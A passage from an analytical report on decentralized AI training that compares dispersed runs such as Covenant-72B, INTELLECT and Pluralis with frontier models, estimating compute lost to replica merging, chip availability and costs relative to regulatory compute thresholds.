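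The network trained for about two days and 1.1 billion tokens before Macrocosmos stopped it to save money. Cruz presents the run as a test of the system, and the training error fell steadily. But at its average speed of about 9,000 tokens a second, the network would have needed three and a half years to process a trillion tokens. The run was also too short to reveal the slowly developing problems that Covenant-72B's developers met late in their run.

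Cruz estimates that the network trained about 65% as fast as the same chips would have in one place. That figure seems to cover only the training phases. The nodes also spent 18% of their time uploading and merging weights, so the overall speed was probably closer to 53%. He expects to recover most of the merging time by taking 100 training steps between exchanges instead of 10.

He also argues that the method is cheap, because 16 A100s cost about $20 an hour and a Covenant-72B node about $50. Both figures are for one replica, but by the six-operations rule, a Covenant-72B node did about 2.4 times as much computation per hour as an Orion-100B replica, so the cost per FLOP was nearly the same. The runs differed mainly in node size. One A100 is far below any proposed cluster threshold, and 16 of them together held a model too large for most single servers to train.

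### Reinforcement learning, and a return to one cluster

INTELLECT-2 was the first large effort to spread reinforcement learning over the internet. Epoch AI counts more than 800 nodes that generated attempts at tasks for the run. In their report on it, Jaghouar and colleagues thank 18 contributors by name, at least eight of whom had already helped with INTELLECT-1. Some contributors had full servers of H100s, while others had weaker machines. The experiments lasted two weeks, and the trainer's chips were rarely idle.

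The system worked better than the training did. The starting point, QwQ-32B, was already a strong reasoning model, and two weeks changed it little:

| Test | QwQ-32B | INTELLECT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, competition mathematics | 76.6% | 78.8% |
| AIME 2025, competition mathematics | 64.8% | 64.9% |
| LiveCodeBench, programming | 66.1% | 67.8% |
| GPQA Diamond, graduate-level science | 66.3% | 66.8% |
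| IFEval, following instructions | 83.4% | 81.5% |

Jaghouar and colleagues explain that QwQ-32B had already undergone a lot of reinforcement learning, which left less to gain and made further training less stable. They expected better results from a fresher model.

Prime Intellect built its next model from an existing open one, but trained it on a single cluster instead of a dispersed network. *INTELLECT-3* (Senghaas, Obeid and colleagues, 2025) describes two months of fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on GLM-4.5-Air-Base, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai that has 106 billion parameters and uses 12 billion of them on each token. The cluster had 512 Nvidia H200s, more than four times as many chips as INTELLECT-1 had at its peak, connected by links of 400 gigabits a second. INTELLECT-3 scored 88.0% on AIME 2025, compared with 82.0% for Z.ai's own finished version of the same base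 model.

This choice matters because reinforcement learning is the easiest kind of training to disperse, and Prime Intellect had more experience of dispersing it than almost anyone. Two details of the run suggest why a single cluster was attractive. First, INTELLECT-3's weights come to about 212 gigabytes at 16-bit precision. Sending them at the speed INTELLECT-2 achieved would take 48 minutes, while a whole training step took only 25 minutes. Sending only the weights that have changed, a method Miahi and Belilovsky published in 2026, could remove most of the obstacle of sending them. Second, INTELLECT-3 updated the weights while the model was partway through an answer, and without this each step took more than twice as long.

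The tasks also differed. INTELLECT-2's training ran programs written by the model on contributors' own machines, and its developers warned that harder coding tasks would need stronger isolation. INTELLECT-3 learned partly by repairing real software projects, and its training used thousands of isolated environments at once, which a company can arrange more easily on hardware it controls. Neither reason for training centrally is permanent, and Senghaas and colleagues designed the software so that it could generate attempts on several clusters. But the most capable model from a leading advocate of decentralized training was trained centrally, so it cannot count as evidence of what dispersed networks can do.

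### The gap to the frontier

The table compares the dispersed pre-training runs with Grok 4, which took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP to train. The last column gives the time a frontier data centre would need for each run's computation, based on Epoch AI's estimate that Microsoft's Fairwater site in Atlanta can perform 3 × 10^20 useful operations a second. That estimate assumes 8-bit arithmetic and chips that work at 30% of their nominal speed.

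| Run | Hardware | FLOP | Grok 4 is larger by | Time at a frontier data centre |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orion-100B (2026) | 48 single A100s, provisioned by the developer | 6.6 × 10^20 | 760,000 times | 2 seconds |
| Node0-7.5B (2025) | Over 1,700 consumer-grade GPUs | 1.6 × 10^21 | 300,000 times | 5 seconds |
| Pluralis-13B (2026) | Mixed, including home machines | 4.9 × 10^21 | 100,000 times | 16 seconds |
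| Pluralis-8B (2026) | 330 contributor nodes, mostly consumer, and Pluralis's own | 2.6 × 10^22 | 19,000 times | 1.5 minutes |
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | Up to 14 nodes of 8 H100s, from 30 contributors | 6 × 10^22 | 8,000 times | 3 minutes |
| Consilience (2025) | Approved contributors' nodes | 2.9 × 10^23 or more | 1,700 times or less | 16 minutes or more |
| Covenant-72B (2026) | About 17 nodes of at least 8 B200s, from over 70 participants | 4.8 × 10^23 | 1,000 times | 27 minutes |
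| Grok 4 (2025) | Data centre | 5 × 10^26 | | 19 days |

The usual claim that dispersed training is a thousand times behind the frontier therefore holds only for the largest dispersed runs. For runs that relied mainly on consumer cards, the gap is at least 19,000 times. The comparison uses a model from 2025 because public estimates are lacking for the closed frontier models of 2026. If frontier runs have kept growing, the true gap is wider.

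The gap in speed is less certain. In December 2025 Epoch AI estimated that Covenant AI's network was performing 9 × 10^17 useful operations a second, about 300 times fewer than the Atlanta site. But the settings that Lidin and colleagues report for Covenant-72B imply only about 7 × 10^16, which would make the Atlanta site more than 4,000 times faster. Epoch AI may have counted machines that were not contributing to the model, or estimated their speed in some other way. The lower figure is probably a better measure of this run, because it follows directly from the number of nodes and the text each one processed.

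Large companies have also spread training across their own distant sites. Nvidia has tested training a 340-billion-parameter model across data centres 1,000 kilometres apart, and Google DeepMind trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four US regions. But the gigawatt-scale sites that companies are now linking, according to Epoch AI, would each be hundreds or thousands of times more powerful than Covenant-72B's entire network. The fact that such sites can share a training run is therefore little evidence that small nodes could replace them.

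The models trained over the internet are also well behind in capability. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, Covenant-72B's chat model scored 40.9%, while INTELLECT-3, which was trained in a data centre, scored 81.9%. The test conditions differed, and INTELLECT-3 reasons at length before it answers, which Covenant-72B was not trained to do. Still, both are open models, and INTELLECT-3 was released first.

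None of the dispersed runs reached the 10^24 FLOP at which the treaty draft would ban training. Covenant-72B used about half that much compute, which is a twentieth of the EU's threshold and a two-hundredth of California's. The treaty draft would still have required prior approval for Covenant-72B, Consilience, INTELLECT-1 and Pluralis-8B, because each used more than 10^22 FLOP. At its average speed, Covenant-72B's network would have needed almost five years to reach the EU's threshold.

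## How much is lost when a run is split many ways

Covenant-72B's network would have needed more than 300 nodes instead of about 17 to reach the EU's threshold in three months, assuming each new node added as much as the existing ones. But in experiments, a model trained on a fixed amount of text usually gets worse as more replicas share the work, so some of the computation is wasted. Faster links would not reduce this loss, which is separate from the time chips spend waiting for data.

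### Why merging replicas wastes computation

Between exchanges, replicas train on different text and drift apart. Rahman pictures the prediction error as a landscape in which two replicas descend parallel valleys. The average of their positions may lie on the hill between the valleys, where the error is higher.

*Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (Horoi, Thérien and colleagues, 2026) compares averaging the replicas' changes with merging models fine-tuned for different tasks. The changes partly conflict, and the conflict gets worse with more models. The paper also reports that a few strong directions of change dominate the averaged pseudo-gradient. With eight replicas of a 178-million-parameter model, weakening only those directions lowered the error from 2.950 to 2.894, compared with 2.881 for conventional training.

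Drift explains only part of the added error. In *How Inner Optimizers Shape Replica Scaling*, Belilovsky, Horoi and colleagues (2026) merged replicas after every step, so the replicas had no time to drift. With 64 replicas and AdamW, the error was still 9.6% higher than in conventional training, compared with 11.4% higher when they merged every 30 steps.

Most of the loss in that test therefore came from the order of two operations. Conventional training averages the gradients before AdamW turns them into a step, while in DiLoCo each replica's AdamW turns its own gradient into a step before any averaging. AdamW scales each gradient by its typical size, so a large gradient and a small one can produce similar steps. Suppose two replicas calculate gradients of 3 and −1 for the same weight, and the optimizer always moves the weight by one unit, with the gradient's sign setting the direction.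 The average gradient is 1, so conventional training takes a full step. In DiLoCo, the replicas would take steps in opposite directions, which average to zero. AdamW's running averages reduce this effect but don't remove it.

Such conflicts become more common as each replica's share of the batch shrinks, because a gradient computed from less text is noisier. If 10,000 replicas shared DeepSeek-V3's batch of 63 million tokens, each would get 6,300 tokens, or roughly ten pages. According to *High dimensional theory of two-phase optimizers* (2026), several workers produce more noise than one at the same total batch size, even with plain SGD in place of AdamW.

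Larger models seem to lose less when a run is split. Rahman attributes this to their replicas following more similar paths. But in Decoupled DiLoCo, the pseudo-gradients of different replicas pointed nearly at right angles to one another, which is hard to reconcile with that explanation, so the reason remains uncertain.

### The scaling laws for DiLoCo

*Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (Charles, Teston and colleagues, 2025) provides the most thorough evidence on model size. The Google researchers compared conventional training with DiLoCo using one, two, four and eight replicas, with an exchange every 30 steps. They trained models of seven sizes, from 35 million to 2.4 billion parameters, on about 20 tokens per parameter, and searched for the best learning rates and batch size for each combination. They then fitted scaling laws, which are formulas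 that predict a model's error from quantities such as its size, and used them to choose settings for models with 4 and 10 billion parameters.

The table shows how far DiLoCo's error was above or below that of conventional training, calculated from the errors they report.

| Parameters | One replica | Two | Four | Eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35 million | −0.1% | +0.7% | +2.0% | +3.9% |
| 550 million | −0.3% | +0.2% | +0.8% | +1.7% |
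| 2.4 billion | −0.4% | −0.1% | +0.3% | +1.1% |
| 4 billion | −0.2% | −0.2% | +0.3% | Not tested |
| 10 billion | −0.2% | −0.2% | +0.3% | Not tested |

With *N* for the number of parameters and *M* for the number of replicas, their combined formula for DiLoCo's error is:

$$L \approx 19.2 \times N^{-0.0985} \times M^{0.0116}$$

Doubling the model's size, and its training text with it, lowers the error by 6.6%. Doubling the number of replicas raises it by 0.8%. The formula treats these effects as independent, so it cannot show the penalty shrinking as models grow. For that, Charles and colleagues also fitted a separate curve for each number of replicas:

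| Training | Fitted error |
|---|---|
| Conventional | 18.1 × N^(−0.0953) |
| DiLoCo, one replica | 18.4 × N^(−0.0961) |
| DiLoCo, two replicas | 18.8 × N^(−0.0969) |
| DiLoCo, four replicas | 19.8 × N^(−0.0992) |
| DiLoCo, eight replicas | 21.1 × N^(−0.1018) |

As models grow, the error falls slightly faster with more replicas, so the curves eventually cross. Four replicas should match conventional training at about 4 billion parameters, and eight at about 10 billion. In the larger runs, however, four replicas were 0.3% behind at both 4 and 10 billion parameters, the same as at 2.4 billion. The penalty may have stopped shrinking, or the predicted settings may have been slightly wrong for models that size. Eight replicas would have been a better test, but the study did not try them above 2.4 billion parameters.

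DiLoCo with a single replica beat conventional training at every size where the researchers tuned both methods. A single-replica run isn't split, so it differs from conventional training only in the extra outer step with momentum every 30 steps. At 4 and 10 billion parameters, the researchers predicted the settings instead of tuning them, and the single replica did better than conventional training with one prediction method and worse with the other.

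A company with one large cluster could use the outer step too, so this result is not an advantage of splitting, though it is often counted as one. When the baseline is a single DiLoCo replica, the 2.4-billion-parameter model's error with eight replicas is 1.5% higher, rather than 1.1%.

The time between exchanges also matters. Charles and colleagues tested intervals of up to 300 steps and found that longer ones did less harm to larger models. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* reports the opposite for intervals of 1,000 steps, which made little difference to a model with 160 million parameters but noticeably harmed models with 600 million and 1.5 billion. The two studies did not test the same intervals, so both may be right.

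### From higher error to wasted computation

An error 1% higher sounds harmless, but the error falls so slowly with scale that lowering it by 1% takes about 23% more computation. Epoch AI therefore converted the results of Charles and colleagues into computation, and estimated that going from one node to eight is like losing a factor of 1.5. If every further eightfold increase costs the same factor again, 10,000 nodes would cost:

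$$1.5^{\log_8 10{,}000} \approx 1.5^{4.43} \approx 6$$

So the network would need six times as many operations as a central cluster to produce an equally good model. Epoch AI presents this as a naive extrapolation, and the result is very sensitive to its starting point. By the same kind of conversion, using eight replicas multiplies the operations needed by about 2.2 for the smallest model in the study and 1.25 for the 2.4-billion-parameter one. Raising those factors to the power of 4.43 gives 35 and 2.7, rather than six.

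The calculation also assumes that every doubling of the number of replicas raises the error by the same percentage, which later experiments contradict. Horoi and colleagues tested up to 128 replicas, while earlier studies had stopped at about 20. For their 178-million-parameter model, going from one replica to two raised the error by 0.5%, while going from 64 to 128 raised it by 5%. Over the whole range, the error rose by 17%, compared with the 6% predicted by the combined formula from Charles and colleagues.

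*LACCO* (2026), which tests a variant of DiLoCo, found a similar pattern on models with 134 million parameters. Ordinary DiLoCo's error rose by 0.7% from two replicas to four, 2.3% from four to eight, and 3.8% from eight to 16. The experiment kept most settings fixed, which may exaggerate the increase.

Results from Belilovsky and colleagues measure the waste more directly. They trained a 512-million-parameter model on 64 replicas with AdamW and got an error of 2.881. A conventionally trained model with 178 million parameters reached 2.880 with about an eighth of the computation, so splitting the larger run wasted about seven-eighths of its computation.

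But AdamW was the worst optimizer tested for this purpose. Two newer ones, SOAP and SPlus, treat each layer's gradient as a whole instead of scaling every number separately, which spreads the noise more evenly. With 96 replicas, SPlus's error was about 2% higher than its own error under conventional training, compared with 12% for AdamW.

The table converts the results for the 512-million-parameter model into extra computation, using a curve drawn through conventionally trained models of two sizes. The figures are rough because the curve is based on only two points.

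| Replicas | Epoch AI's extrapolation | AdamW, compared with conventional AdamW | Best split run, compared with best conventional run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1.5 times | 1.5 times | 1.2 times |
| 16 | 1.7 times | 2.1 times | 1.4 times |
| 32 | 2.0 times | 3.6 times | 1.6 times |
| 64 | 2.3 times | 8 times | 2.0 times |
| 96 | 2.4 times | More than 8 times | 2.4 times |

Epoch AI's guess is close for the best optimizers but far too low for AdamW beyond about 16 replicas. Even with the best optimizers, the loss was growing faster at the end of the range than the guess assumes. If it kept growing at the rate seen between 64 and 96 replicas, it would reach a factor of about 12 at 10,000 replicas.

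There are also reasons to expect a smaller loss. The penalty shrank as models grew from 178 million to 512 million parameters, and a frontier model would have hundreds of times as many. Better merging also helps. Horoi and colleagues cut the penalty at 128 replicas from 16.5% to 9.7% of the conventional error by evening out the strength of the different directions in the averaged pseudo-gradient, though they tested no model above 1 billion parameters. Finally, several nodes can share one replica, so a run on 10,000 nodes need not have 10,000 replicas.

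Charles and colleagues tried four formulas for the combined effect of model size and replicas. The simple formula above was not the best at predicting their held-out results, and they left the correct form as an open problem. Several formulas can fit the results for one to eight replicas almost equally well and still give enormously different predictions for 10,000 replicas.

### Small nodes and overtrained models

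Small nodes also waste computation by limiting the size of the model. A node at the treaty draft's limit can hold a replica of only about 100 billion parameters at 32-bit precision, so a larger run on such nodes can use more text but not a bigger model.

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, showed why that is inefficient. They trained more than 400 models, with 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, and concluded that parameters and training tokens should grow in equal proportion. To test this, they trained Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. It clearly outperformed Gopher, which was trained with the same amount of computation but had 280 billion parameters and used 300 billion tokens. The resulting rule of thumb is about 20 tokens per parameter (*Agentic Large Language Models*, 2026).

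One of their methods was to fit the error with this formula:

$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

*E* is the error that even a perfect model would make, because text is partly unpredictable. The middle term is the error added by having too few parameters, and the last is the error added by training on too few tokens. More text shrinks only the last term. Once that term is small, further training reduces the error very little, because the middle term changes only with the model's size.

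The 20-token rule and the estimate of six operations per parameter per token together give the best model size for each amount of computation. The last two columns show what happens if the model is limited to 100 billion parameters.

| Training compute | Best number of parameters | Tokens for that model | Tokens for a 100-billion-parameter model | Compared with the 20-token rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
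| 10^24 FLOP | 91 billion | 1.8 trillion | 1.7 trillion | 0.8 times |
| 10^25 FLOP | 290 billion | 5.8 trillion | 17 trillion | 8 times |
| 10^26 FLOP | 910 billion | 18 trillion | 170 trillion | 80 times |

At the level where the treaty draft would ban training, the memory limit therefore hardly matters. At California's threshold it matters a great deal.

Training beyond the 20-token rule, or overtraining, is common and often deliberate, because a smaller model is cheaper to run afterwards. Meta trained Llama 2 7B on about 14 times as many tokens as the rule recommends. Charles and colleagues also tested DiLoCo with four and 16 times the recommended amount, using up to four replicas, and its performance relative to conventional training barely changed. So overtraining does not seem to make splitting more harmful, but a run split across small nodes may need far more overtraining than a developer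 would choose.

There may not be enough text either. Rahman acknowledges that his largest runs would need tens of trillions of different tokens, more than anyone has yet assembled from the open web. Repeating text would teach the model less each time.

Splitting each replica across several nodes avoids the memory limit, but it requires compression, which raised the error in Obeidi and colleagues' small-scale tests.

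### How far Rahman's estimate can be trusted

In a May 2026 study, Rahman combines these losses in one model and concludes that runs above current thresholds look feasible on small nodes, with hardware costing from the low millions of dollars at 10^24 FLOP to billions at 10^26 FLOP.

In most of the runs Rahman models, merging many replicas causes the largest loss from splitting. It loses between 10% and 85% of the useful computation, while infrequent exchanges lose 2% to 10% and compressing the pseudo-gradients loses about 1%. He then makes a separate deduction for overtraining.

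By these figures, the largest run would achieve much less than its 10^26 FLOP suggests. That figure is what remains after the losses from splitting, so the chips would perform about 2.5 × 10^26 operations. After the deduction for overtraining, the run is equivalent to only about 2 × 10^25 FLOP of well-allocated training in one place. More than nine-tenths of the work would be wasted, and Grok 4's training would be about 25 times larger than this equivalent.

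Rahman's own estimate does not support his claim that dispersed training can produce models "as capable as current frontier models". He argues that the deduction is too harsh for moderate overtraining, since a smaller model is cheaper to run. That is reasonable, but his largest run is heavily overtrained.

The legal conclusion is better supported, because thresholds are based on the number of operations, not the quality of the trained AI, so even a very wasteful run can exceed them. The model's estimates of every kind of loss are also small at 10^24 FLOP.

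The estimates rely on large extrapolations. Rahman fitted the main efficiency factors to experiments with at most 16 billion parameters and 16 replicas, then applied them to models 10 to 300 times larger and to up to 250 times as many replicas. A more pessimistic assumption about the loss from compressing activations is enough to roughly halve the value of the biggest networks. The formula for overtraining also comes from much smaller runs, and Rahman says the error could go in either direction. He describes his extrapolations as generally pessimistic and treats Covenant-72B as support for them, but that run merged few replicas and had no conventional run to compare it with.

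The tests with 64 to 128 replicas, which appeared after his study, suggest that merging a very large number of replicas loses more than a steady trend would imply, but that better optimizers and merging rules can recover much of the loss. All those tests used models with fewer than 1 billion parameters, so they cannot confirm or refute his figures for models hundreds of times larger.

### An experiment that would settle it

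In the missing experiment, researchers would train the same model on the same text conventionally and with 8, 64, 512 and several thousand replicas, tuning the settings each time. They would repeat this at several model sizes, up to at least 10 billion parameters, and train a series of smaller conventional models to estimate how much wasted computation each increase in error represents. All the replicas could be in one data centre, because the loss comes from how the replicas are merged, not from the distance between them.

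Training a 10-billion-parameter model on 200 billion tokens takes 1.2 × 10^22 FLOP. Five such runs would take about as much computation as training INTELLECT-1 did, although tuning would multiply the total. Testing the memory limit as well would require some runs in which several nodes share each replica, and others that train on far more than 20 tokens per parameter.

The most informative experiment would measure how the efficiency loss at a thousand or more replicas changes with model size. If the loss nearly disappears as models grow, a large network would need only slightly more chips than a data centre to do the same work in the same time. If it stays at a factor of six or more, the network would need at least six times as many.

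## Whether enough chips could be gathered

A dispersed network can make up for wasted computation by using more chips, if it can gather enough of them. Covenant-72B, probably the largest dispersed run so far, used about 17 servers at a time, while the largest data centres are now approaching or passing a million H100-equivalents. Because of this shortage of chips, Sevilla of Epoch AI expects dispersed networks to stay behind the frontier for the rest of the decade. Passing a legal threshold takes far fewer chips than reaching the frontier, and many more organisations could afford them.

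### How long catching up would take

Sevilla gets his twentyfold yearly growth from a rise of about 600,000-fold in the largest dispersed runs since 2020. Against fivefold growth at the frontier, the gap would shrink by a factor of four each year. Starting from a gap of 1,000, closing it takes

$$t = \frac{\ln 1000}{\ln(20/5)} \approx 5.0 \text{ years}$$

Epoch AI gives five and a half years, perhaps because it used unrounded figures. A gap of about 2,000 would produce that result at the same growth rates.

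The twentyfold trend began with very small training runs. If the largest run at the end of 2025 took 6 × 10^23 FLOP, the top of Epoch AI's range, then a 600,000-fold rise means the trend started at about 10^18 FLOP, which one H100 could do in 17 minutes at its nominal speed. Growing from there to a dozen or so servers took good engineering but little hardware. Another thousandfold increase would take about 17,000 servers like Covenant-72B's.

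Growth already seems to have slowed. Prime Intellect finished training INTELLECT-1 in November 2024, and Covenant AI announced Covenant-72B in March 2026 with eight times the computation. Eightfold in 16 months is about fivefold a year, no faster than the frontier. Pluralis-8B, Orion-100B and Pluralis-13B came later and were all smaller. Two runs are too few to establish a new trend, but the catch-up time is very sensitive to the growth rate:

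| Growth of dispersed runs per year | Growth of frontier runs per year | Time to close a gap of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 20-fold | 4-fold | 4.3 years |
| 20-fold | 5-fold | 5 years |
| 14-fold (600,000-fold over five full years) | 5-fold | 6.7 years |
| 10-fold | 5-fold | 10 years |
| 5-fold | 3-fold | 13.5 years |
| 5-fold | 5-fold | Never |

The frontier could slow down too. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts the frontier's recent growth at four- to fivefold a year, though there is little data on closed models since early 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic have been growing faster than the AI industry as a whole, but they can do so only until they use most of the world's AI chips, after which chip production would limit them. However, a chip shortage severe enough to slow the frontier would be unlikely to help a dispersed network grow.

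The calculation's end point is also hard to believe. If training compute grew fivefold a year for five years from Grok 4, a frontier run would take about 1.6 × 10^30 FLOP. Finishing it in 100 days would take roughly 300 million H100-equivalents running at 30% of their 8-bit speed, which is 15 times as many as chipmakers had sold by the end of 2025.

### Folding@home and Bitcoin

Sevilla also asks how large such a network could plausibly get, and looks at two that already exist. Folding@home is the largest volunteer computing project to date. It uses people's spare computing power to simulate proteins, and at its peak it performed 2.43 × 10^18 operations a second. Over 100 days, that would come to

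$$2.43 \times 10^{18} \times 8.64 \times 10^{6} \approx 2 \times 10^{25} \text{ FLOP}$$

This total is twice the EU's threshold, but only a twenty-fifth of the compute used to train Grok 4. *Protocol Learning, Decentralized Frontier Risk and the No-Off Problem* (Long, 2024) gives a peak of 1.2 × 10^18, which would halve the total. The two figures may count operations differently.

Even the lower figure overstates what volunteers could contribute. Folding@home reached its peak only briefly, in March 2020, when people wanted to help with research on the new coronavirus. Of its more than two million devices, 1.4 million were ordinary processors, which are poorly suited to training. It could also give each device its own piece of work, without having to merge a shared model as training requires. Chips have since improved so much that about 2,400 H100s would match that peak in nominal speed, at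 a cost of some $76 million at the treaty drafters' price.

Bitcoin's network is far larger. It was running at about 943 exahashes per second (one exahash is 10^18 guesses at the mining puzzle). Sevilla values its equipment at about $30 billion, using a mining company's estimate that each exahash per second costs $30 million in machines and infrastructure. The same money would buy an AI data centre of roughly one gigawatt, which could train a model using 3 × 10^27 FLOP, six times the compute used to train Grok 4.

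From these two cases, Sevilla concludes that dispersed networks could grow 30- to 3,000-fold. If training also took longer, runs could grow 50- to 5,000-fold, and he thinks the current pace could last three to six years. But at twentyfold a year, a 50-fold increase takes 16 months and a 5,000-fold increase less than three years. Unless better chips raise these limits, even a network as large as Bitcoin's would stop growing well before the five years needed to catch up.

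### The world's stock of chips

A third comparison is with all the AI chips in the world. Most of these figures have changed considerably since December 2025:

| | Epoch AI, December 2025 | Later figures |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips worldwide | 15.7 million H100-equivalents | About 20 million sold by the end of 2025, of which 12 to 16 million were running |
| Largest data centre | About 300,000 H100-equivalents | 760,000 in May 2026, with 1.1 million projected for July |
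| Its share of the world's chips | Under 2% | About 3%, if the stock keeps tripling each year |
| Useful speed of a frontier site | 3 × 10^20 operations a second | About 7 × 10^20, on the same assumptions |
| Useful speed of the largest dispersed network | 9 × 10^17 operations a second | About 7 × 10^16 for Covenant-72B |

The lower figure in the last row is a separate estimate based on the settings that Lidin and colleagues report, so it does not mean that the network shrank. The site projected for July 2026 would be about 10,000 times as fast as Covenant-72B.

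According to Epoch AI, the size of the largest site doubles every seven months, or grows a little over threefold a year. The world's stock of chips is growing about as fast. Individual sites hold only a small share of that stock, so a dispersed network could in principle draw on many more chips elsewhere.

Most of those chips are in use or belong to large companies. By Epoch AI's count, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the total at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. The remaining 29% comes to nearly 6 million H100-equivalents. Matching a site of 1.1 million H100-equivalents would take about a fifth of that remainder if splitting the run wasted no computation. If it wasted five-sixths, as Epoch AI's rough extrapolation for 10,000 nodes suggests, the run would need about 6.6 million H100-equivalents, which is more than the entire remainder.

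The estimates in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) add up to about 6 million H100-equivalents used by the five leading AI developers at the end of 2025. That leaves more than half of the world's AI chips, but many of these are already used to recommend posts and advertisements, serve cloud customers or run smaller companies' models. Hourly GPU prices rose by about 30% in early 2026, which suggests there is little spare capacity.

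The total in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* covers specialised chips from five large designers but leaves out gaming cards, which are what most volunteers would have.

### What a run of each size would need

Covenant-72B gives a rough idea of what it would cost to rent hardware that is already suitable. Each of its servers, with eight B200 chips, did about 3.5 × 10^20 FLOP a day, and such a server costs about $50 an hour to rent. The table assumes a 100-day run and no further loss of efficiency from adding servers, so the rows with more servers are too optimistic. A B200 counts as about 2.25 H100-equivalents.

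| Target | FLOP | Servers | Share of AI chips sold by the end of 2025 | Rent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty draft's ban | 10^24 | 28 | 0.0025% | $3.4 million |
| EU threshold | 10^25 | 280 | 0.025% | $34 million |
| California's threshold | 10^26 | 2,800 | 0.25% | $340 million |
| Same computation as Grok 4 | 5 × 10^26 | 14,000 | 1.3% | $1.7 billion |

The world has more than enough chips for any of these runs. The $20 million that Prime Intellect had raised by 2025 would pay for a run above the treaty draft's limit, but not one above the EU's threshold. OpenAI, which reportedly spent $16 billion on cloud computing in 2025, could afford any run in the table.

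What holds a network back depends on who supplies the hardware:

| Supplier | Money | Chips | Power | Coordination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volunteers | They pay for their own machines and electricity | Mostly gaming cards | Spread over many homes | Machines come and go constantly |
| Contributors paid in tokens | Depends on the token's price | The network must match ordinary rents | Contributors find their own | The organisers can fall out or leave |
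| Renters using several cloud companies | They pay the full market price | Supply is tight | The cloud companies provide it | Several suppliers, each with its own records |
| Large firms | Ample for a few | They already use much of the supply | The main reason to use several sites | One operator decides |
| States | Ample for the richest | Export controls restrict some | Governments can give a project priority | Simple at home, hard across borders |

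### Volunteers

Pluralis-8B shows how many home machines a large run would need. Its 330 contributor nodes, along with Pluralis's own, did 2.6 × 10^22 FLOP in 40 days. At that rate, reaching the EU's threshold in 100 days would take about 50,000 nodes, and matching Grok 4 would take 2.5 million. The second figure is more devices than Folding@home had at its peak, and nearly all of them would need a good graphics card. The true numbers would be higher, because Pluralis supplied part of the computing power itself and efficiency falls as more machines join.

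Volunteers might conceivably train a model above the EU's threshold if they cared about the project as much as people cared about the coronavirus in 2020. They are very unlikely to keep up with frontier models, because the computing power used to train those models grows fivefold a year.

### The case for paying contributors

Long agrees that volunteers will never be enough, so he proposes giving contributors part-ownership of the model in proportion to the computation they supply. Owners would hold credentials that let them use the model or sell access to it, so people would use their machines to train whichever model they expected to be most valuable.

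Long's main evidence is still the comparison between Bitcoin's 17 gigawatts and the 0.24 gigawatts that Meta's 350,000 H100s would draw. He compares watts because mining involves no floating-point arithmetic, which training needs. But the mining machines themselves cannot train a model, and AI equipment costs far more per watt. The mining company's estimate comes to about $2 million per megawatt of mining equipment. For a 10-gigawatt AI project, Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* gives $150 billion for servers and $90 billion for construction, or $24 million per megawatt. At that rate, 17 gigawatts of AI equipment would cost about $400 billion, more than 13 times what Bitcoin's miners have invested.

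The comparison is also out of date. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) estimates that one Indiana site that Amazon runs for Anthropic can now draw 1,037 megawatts, over four times as much as Meta's 350,000 chips. The 99 AI data centres Epoch AI tracks have a combined capacity of 15.7 gigawatts, close to Bitcoin's 17, and they are only part of the industry.

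Long's plan also needs a model that nobody can copy out of the network. Otherwise, he says, someone could take the finished model and run it more cheaply in a data centre, making the contributors' credentials worthless. When he wrote in 2024, no system combined all the properties needed even for the training, and he left the technical details of ownership to later work. Covenant-72B does not test the idea, because its developers paid contributors in tokens and let anyone download the weights.

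Long's network would also reward whoever computes most cheaply, and he notes that large data centres could join. They would probably earn much of the reward, so a successful network might be less dispersed than he hopes. Miners can work independently, but each extra replica in a training run adds less than the one before.

### What happened to the largest token network

Covenant-72B ran on Bittensor, a blockchain that rewards useful computation with a token called TAO. The payments attracted powerful hardware, but not much of it. Jack Clark wrote in *ImportAI 449* (2026) that the resulting model would have pleased people in 2023 or 2024 but might seem old-fashioned in 2026.

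One month after the announcement, the organisers left. According to BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* (2026), Covenant AI founder Sam Dare accused a Bittensor co-founder of controlling the supposedly decentralized network and sold about $10 million worth of TAO. The token's price fell by 20–28%, which made rewards paid in TAO worth less. BlockEden.xyz sells services to crypto developers, so its account of the market deserves some caution.

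Other contributors restarted Covenant AI's projects from the public code, which supports the claim that such a network can survive the loss of its organisers. These contributors then announced a model with a trillion parameters, about 14 times as many as Covenant-72B. Even on the same amount of text, training it at Covenant-72B's average speed would have taken about three years. Dendrite Holdings' *Teutonic-I 10B*, a model later released under the project's new name, has 10 billion parameters and came out of an open competition to improve a model.

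Other token networks reportedly have more hardware. BlockEden.xyz reports that Gensyn's network had the equivalent of more than 5,000 H100s on its first day in April 2026. If all of those chips were suitable and joined one training run, the run could pass the EU's threshold within weeks, but their combined capacity would be less than half a percent of the largest data centre's.

### Renters, firms and states

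A developer who rents from several cloud companies doesn't have to pay to build anything, but has to compete for chips with the richest companies in the industry. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year for all of xAI's Colossus 1, which has about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of Colossus 2. Smaller amounts are much easier to get, and the 280 servers needed for a training run at the EU's threshold would be an ordinary order for a large cloud company. The main obstacle to renting in secret is the cloud companies' records, which Heim and Pilz pointed to in *Transformer*.

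A large firm that is free to build where it likes has little reason to use small nodes. Epoch AI worked out how a company could split a 10-gigawatt run, a hundred times larger than Grok 4's, among 23 sites in the eastern United States. The sites would be near gas power plants with 300 to 800 megawatts of spare capacity and connected by 4,800 kilometres of dedicated fibre. The network would cost about $410 million, less than 1% of the cost of building the data centres, and would add at most five days to a 100-day run.

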